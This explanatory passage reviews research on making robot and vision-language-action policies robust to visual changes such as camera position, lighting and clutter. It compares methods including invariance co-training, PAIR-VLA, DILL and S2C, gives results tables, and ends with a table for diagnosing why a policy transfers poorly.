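Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, trained real robot arms to handle new camera positions, lighting and clutter. The tasks included putting a pen in a cup and opening a tap. The robots learned by imitation, from 200 human demonstrations per task, so the results do not directly show what happens when a policy learns from reward.

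The method adds pictures of motionless scenes, which are easier to collect than demonstrations because they don't include actions. Some came from simulators and others from real cameras. One loss pulls the features of two pictures together if they show the same state and pushes them apart otherwise. Two further losses train the encoder to predict the change in camera position and the location of important objects.

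Averaged over the three kinds of change, the full method raised success by about 40% over plain imitation and by more than 18% over a version that used image generators to vary the demonstrations. These figures are probably percentage points, since the paper's other averages are. Adding real pictures of motionless scenes to the demonstrations and simulated pictures raised success by about 7 points.

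A comparison that used the same added data for both versions is more informative about the loss. Both trained on robot recordings from the public DROID collection, one with ordinary imitation and the other with the invariance method.

| Task and change | Imitation with DROID | Invariance method with DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Pen in cup, new camera position | 20% | 60% |
| Book in container, new camera position | 30% | 70% |
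| Pen in cup, clutter | 50% | 70% |
| Book in container, clutter | 55% | 75% |

With 20 trials per method, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ±21 points. The gains for new camera positions are fairly convincing, but each gain for clutter could be due to chance. The added data were the same, so greater variety cannot explain the difference.

The camera-prediction loss forces the encoder to keep information about where the camera is, yet adding it together with the object-location loss raised average success by about 29 points. This suggests that a better encoder is not always a more invariant one. One likely reason is that the robot acts by moving in space, so it has to convert an object's position in the picture into a position in the room, and that conversion depends on the camera. An encoder can therefore help the policy correct for an irrelevant feature by recording it.

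The success rate under new camera positions also rose with the number of simulated scenes. With ten views per scene, it rose from 27% with 100 scenes to 43% with 10,000. With 10,000 scenes, increasing the number of views per scene from 5 to 20 raised the success rate from 38% to 48%.

### Vision-language-action models

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. They trained the model OpenVLA to pick up objects in a simulator with 16 table appearances, then tested it with new tables, textures overlaid on the image, and image noise. Reinforcement learning with PPO did substantially better than supervised fine-tuning when objects or the robot started in new positions, and moderately better with new objects and instructions. The two methods did about equally well under visual changes.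 This fits the earlier argument that reward cannot favour an invariant policy if relying on irrelevant features never lowers reward on the training images.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, added that missing signal to PPO. For each picture o, their method PAIR-VLA creates one version o⁺ with a new background and no distractor objects, and another version o⁻ in which the target object has moved. The training loss is

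L_PPO + α KL(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o⁺)) − β min(c, KL(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o⁻))).

The α term penalises reactions to the background, and the β term rewards reactions to the target, up to a limit c. Suppose α = β = 1 and c = 2. The two terms add 0 to the loss for a policy that ignores both the background and the target, and also for a policy whose divergence is 2 in both comparisons. A policy that ignores the background and reacts to the target with a divergence of 2 lowers the loss by 2. The two terms do not depend on whether the reaction is correct, so moving away from the target would count as much as moving towards it, and only the task reward distinguishes the two.

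In simulation, PAIR-VLA raised average success under unseen changes by 16.6 percentage points over plain PPO for π0.5 and by 9.1 points for OpenVLA. The changes included new lighting, which the added terms never used. Training with the background term also improved success when the target was in a new position. The correct action changes with the target's position, so greater invariance cannot be the direct cause. A plausible explanation is that a policy that can no longer rely on the background learns to use the target's position instead.

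Averaging results over several kinds of change can hide which ones a method helps with. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* tested a method called DILL on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered images, after adapting every model to the unaltered tasks.

| Model | Success, unaltered | Success, altered | Drop |
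|---|---|---|---|
| DILL | 81.6% | 69.1% | 12.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 57.7% | 37.6 |

DILL had the smaller drop and the higher average success rate under changes even though it did worse on the unaltered tasks, so better training performance cannot explain its lead. The lead came from its results under sensor noise and camera changes. Under camera changes, it succeeded 68.4% of the time, while every competing model stayed below 11%. But OpenVLA-OFT did better than DILL under new backgrounds and lighting, so these results favor OpenVLA-OFT for a robot with a fixed camera and changing light, despite DILL's higher average.

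### Reinforcement learning on a real robot

Policies that perform almost equally well in training can transfer very differently. *Semantics-to-Contact* (Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to insert chargers, USB plugs and test tubes. Its method, S2C, uses a vision-language model to find the target and then a learned policy to make contact. The paper compared S2C with HIL-SERL and HIL-ConRFT, two methods for reinforcement learning on real robots in which a person can take over during training. The table shows averages over six tasks with 20 trials each. Object positions varied in every row.

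| Appearance | HIL-SERL | HIL-ConRFT | S2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black tablecloth, as in training | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Patterned tablecloth | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Strong sunlight | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Coloured light | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Red tablecloth and flashing light | 9% | 13% | 83% |

During training, S2C separates the robot and the relevant objects from the rest of the picture and replaces the background with random textures. It also varies the colour and brightness of the objects. It uses no consistency loss. In tests on two of the tasks with strong sunlight and a red tablecloth, the full method succeeded in 30 of 40 trials. It succeeded in 22 without the vision-language model and in none without the altered pictures.

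The altered pictures were therefore necessary for transfer, and the most natural explanation is that they made the policy more invariant. Qiao and colleagues did not measure invariance, but one could do so by keeping the robot still, changing the tablecloth under it, and recording the policy's actions.

S2C's limits also match what it varied. It coped with clutter and tablecloths of other colours, but it failed completely with a black charger and never inserted the charger when there were foreign objects inside the power strip. The charger's colour does not change how to insert it, so the first failure is a reaction to an irrelevant feature that the random colour changes did not cover. Foreign objects in the strip may block or hide the socket, so they are more than a change of appearance.

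### When invariance cannot help

Even a perfectly invariant policy may take the wrong actions if the physics has changed. Testing appearance and dynamics separately shows how much of the lost return invariance could recover. Suppose a policy's return is 90 in training, 80 with a new appearance, 50 with a slippery floor and 40 with both changes. If the policy ignored the new appearance but otherwise acted as before, its return with both changes would be 50. Invariance could therefore recover only 10 of the 50 points lost.

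A new layout can put the agent in a state it never encountered in training, such as one where the coin is behind an unfamiliar wall. Comparing renderings of familiar states doesn't teach the agent what to do there. Testing the agent on the new layout drawn in the training style shows how much of the drop in performance comes from the layout.

When image corruption removes information a task needs, the resulting drop in return can look like poor invariance. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) tested a fixed controller under six unseen kinds of image corruption, using a fixed network to adapt the images before they reached the controller. Average return over eight tasks ranged from 536 with blur to 744 with random noise. In one task, return was nearly the same with blur (858) as with noise (860). In another, it was 325 with blur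 and 910 with noise. Blur may have erased small details that only the second task needs, or the controller may react badly to blurred images. Training a new controller on blurred images would help determine which explanation is right.

Finally, a policy that never learned the task can't show whether invariance improves transfer. In Sun and colleagues' box-pushing task, SAC had a return of −25.3 in training and −24.2 in the hard test. The return did not drop, but only because the agent failed in both.

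### Diagnosing a failure from divergence and return

The table applies to a single trained policy. Divergence is measured between images of the same state in the training appearance and the new one. "Low" means that both the average and the highest sampled values are low, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Divergence | Training return | Return in new setting | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
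| Low | High | High | The policy ignores the change | Try stronger changes, and move a relevant object to see whether the policy responds |
| High | High | High | It switches between equally good actions, or recovers from mistakes | Compare the action values and the later states |
| High | High | Low | It reacts to a distractor, or the new picture lacks information | Train a new policy on the altered pictures |
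| Low on average, with a few high values | High | Low | It reacts at a few decisive moments | Find the first step at which the actions differ, and substitute the training picture there |
| Low | High | Low | The dynamics or layout changed, or the sample missed a rare reaction | Run the new setting in the training appearance, and test more states |
| Low | Low | Low | The policy is nearly random, or repeats the same action | Measure entropy and the response to relevant changes |
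| High | Low | Low | It has not learned the task and also reacts to the appearance | Improve the training return first, then measure again |

A policy can transfer poorly for more than one reason. A robot that drives badly on a wet road at sunset may be both reacting to the light and slipping. If it still drives badly when the simulator shows the wet road in noon light, training it to ignore the light will solve only part of the problem.

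The table also assumes that only the policy receives the image. S2C's failure with the black charger could have come from the vision-language model, which guides the arm to the target, or from the policy, which inserts the plug. Placing the arm in front of the socket by hand would test the policy without the vision-language model. If the insertion then succeeds, the vision-language model caused the failure, and making the policy more invariant would not help.
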